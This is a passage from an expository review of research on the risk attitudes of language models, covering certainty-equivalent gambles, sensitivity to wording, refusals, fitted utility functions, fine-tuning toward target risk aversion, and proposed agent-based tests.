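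Most recent measurements of trained agents concern language models, and most use only the first two steps of the procedure. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, repeating each offer 50 times. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure is effectively risk-neutral, because the sure amounts rise in whole tokens and a neutral model that takes a sure 10 over the gamble switches between 9 and 10.

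The experiments also varied the wording, the order of the options and the answer format. The certainty equivalent hardly changed for three of the four frontier models, but it moved by up to 1.46 tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but its figures measure spread, so they show that Opus 5 was the least stable.

Rescaling showed that near-neutrality in small gambles doesn't extend to large ones. The gambles paid half or one and a half times their mean, with equal probability:

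| Model | Certainty equivalent below the mean at $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |

Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of the mean throughout. Exponential utility with a fixed κ can't explain the behaviour of the three models that were already cautious at $10. An agent with that utility and a 5% discount at $10 would have a 48% discount at $1,000, close to the maximum of 50%.

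Risk attitude also depended on who would benefit. In the token gamble, Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 9.10 when choosing for itself and 7.98 when choosing for a person. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, the figures were 9.60 and 7.76. A test that doesn't specify a beneficiary may therefore not show how a model will act for a user.

Realistic scenarios are harder to interpret because the stated number may not be the quantity that matters. In one scenario, a pension fund chooses between a sure annual return for a decade and a gamble with an even chance of earning 12% every year or 2% every year over the same period. The gamble's average rate is 7%, but its average final wealth is the same as a steady 8.0% would produce. A model that is risk-neutral about money should therefore choose the gamble over a sure 7.5%, although a tester who scores annual rates would call this choice risk-seeking.

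Refusals can also distort the results. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the questions about its own autonomy when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Counting refusals as safe choices would have made the model look extremely cautious just because of the order of the options.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offer a neat way to separate risk attitude from choice randomness. They asked twelve models to pick between two investments by writing a single letter, and fitted the utility

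mean − β × (standard deviation² + mean²)

with returns in percent. A model's sampling temperature changes how strongly it responds to both terms, but not their ratio, so it leaves β unchanged. They also swapped the labels on every pair to cancel a preference for one position.

All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between 0.0031 and 0.0114. By this formula, an investment with a mean return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% is equivalent to a guaranteed return of 7.1% for the least risk-averse model and −1.4% for the most risk-averse. But adding a clearly worse third option often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, so the fitted utility doesn't fully describe these choices.

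Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned a small Llama model towards chosen values of β. With a target of 0.0001 they got 0.000087, and with a target of 0.0045 they got 0.00456. These results miss the targets by about 4.3 and 3.5 of their reported standard errors, although they say both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. The errors of 13% and 1% are still small for most purposes.

How a question is asked can also change the answer. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a model $100 and asks the most it would pay to play a gamble. Under exponential utility, this price equals the certainty equivalent, because adding the same sure amount to every outcome doesn't change which option is preferred. Under a square-root utility that includes the starting money, the highest price for a 50% chance of winning $100 is $43.75, while the certainty equivalent of the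 winnings alone is $25. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), two models imitated survey respondents, and their answers for people in Nanjing and Hong Kong were less accurate in Chinese than in English.

### Choices with consequences

In all these studies, the model describes a choice that is never carried out. Mikaelson and colleagues told models that the tokens would determine how many processors an AI received, how strongly steering would push its answers towards helpfulness, or how much money a person got. Eight of the nine models responded to at least one of these consequences, and 18 of the 20 reliable shifts were towards caution. Gemini 3.8 Flash responded only to money for a person. Mikaelson and colleagues delivered none of these payoffs, and they warn that such answers may not predict what an agent does.

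*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) comes closer to a behavioural test. Agents built on Llama-3.3-70B look for food in a simulation with predators, so their choices affect what happens to them in the task. Their fitted risk preference averaged 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.74 and 0.33 for people. The agents chose safer places and differed less from one another. The analysis estimates learning speed separately, so slow learning is less likely to be mistaken for caution. However, the difference in average risk preference is small compared with the variation among people.

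A stronger test for a tool-using agent could build the example gamble into its task. On each call, the agent would choose between a database that always returns one useful record and another that returns four records one time in five and otherwise none. The records would be available for the rest of the task, and the tester could apply all five steps. The score has to count every record equally. If the agent needs four records on its last call to finish the task, the unreliable database is the correct choice, and the tester can't infer the agent's attitude to risk from it.
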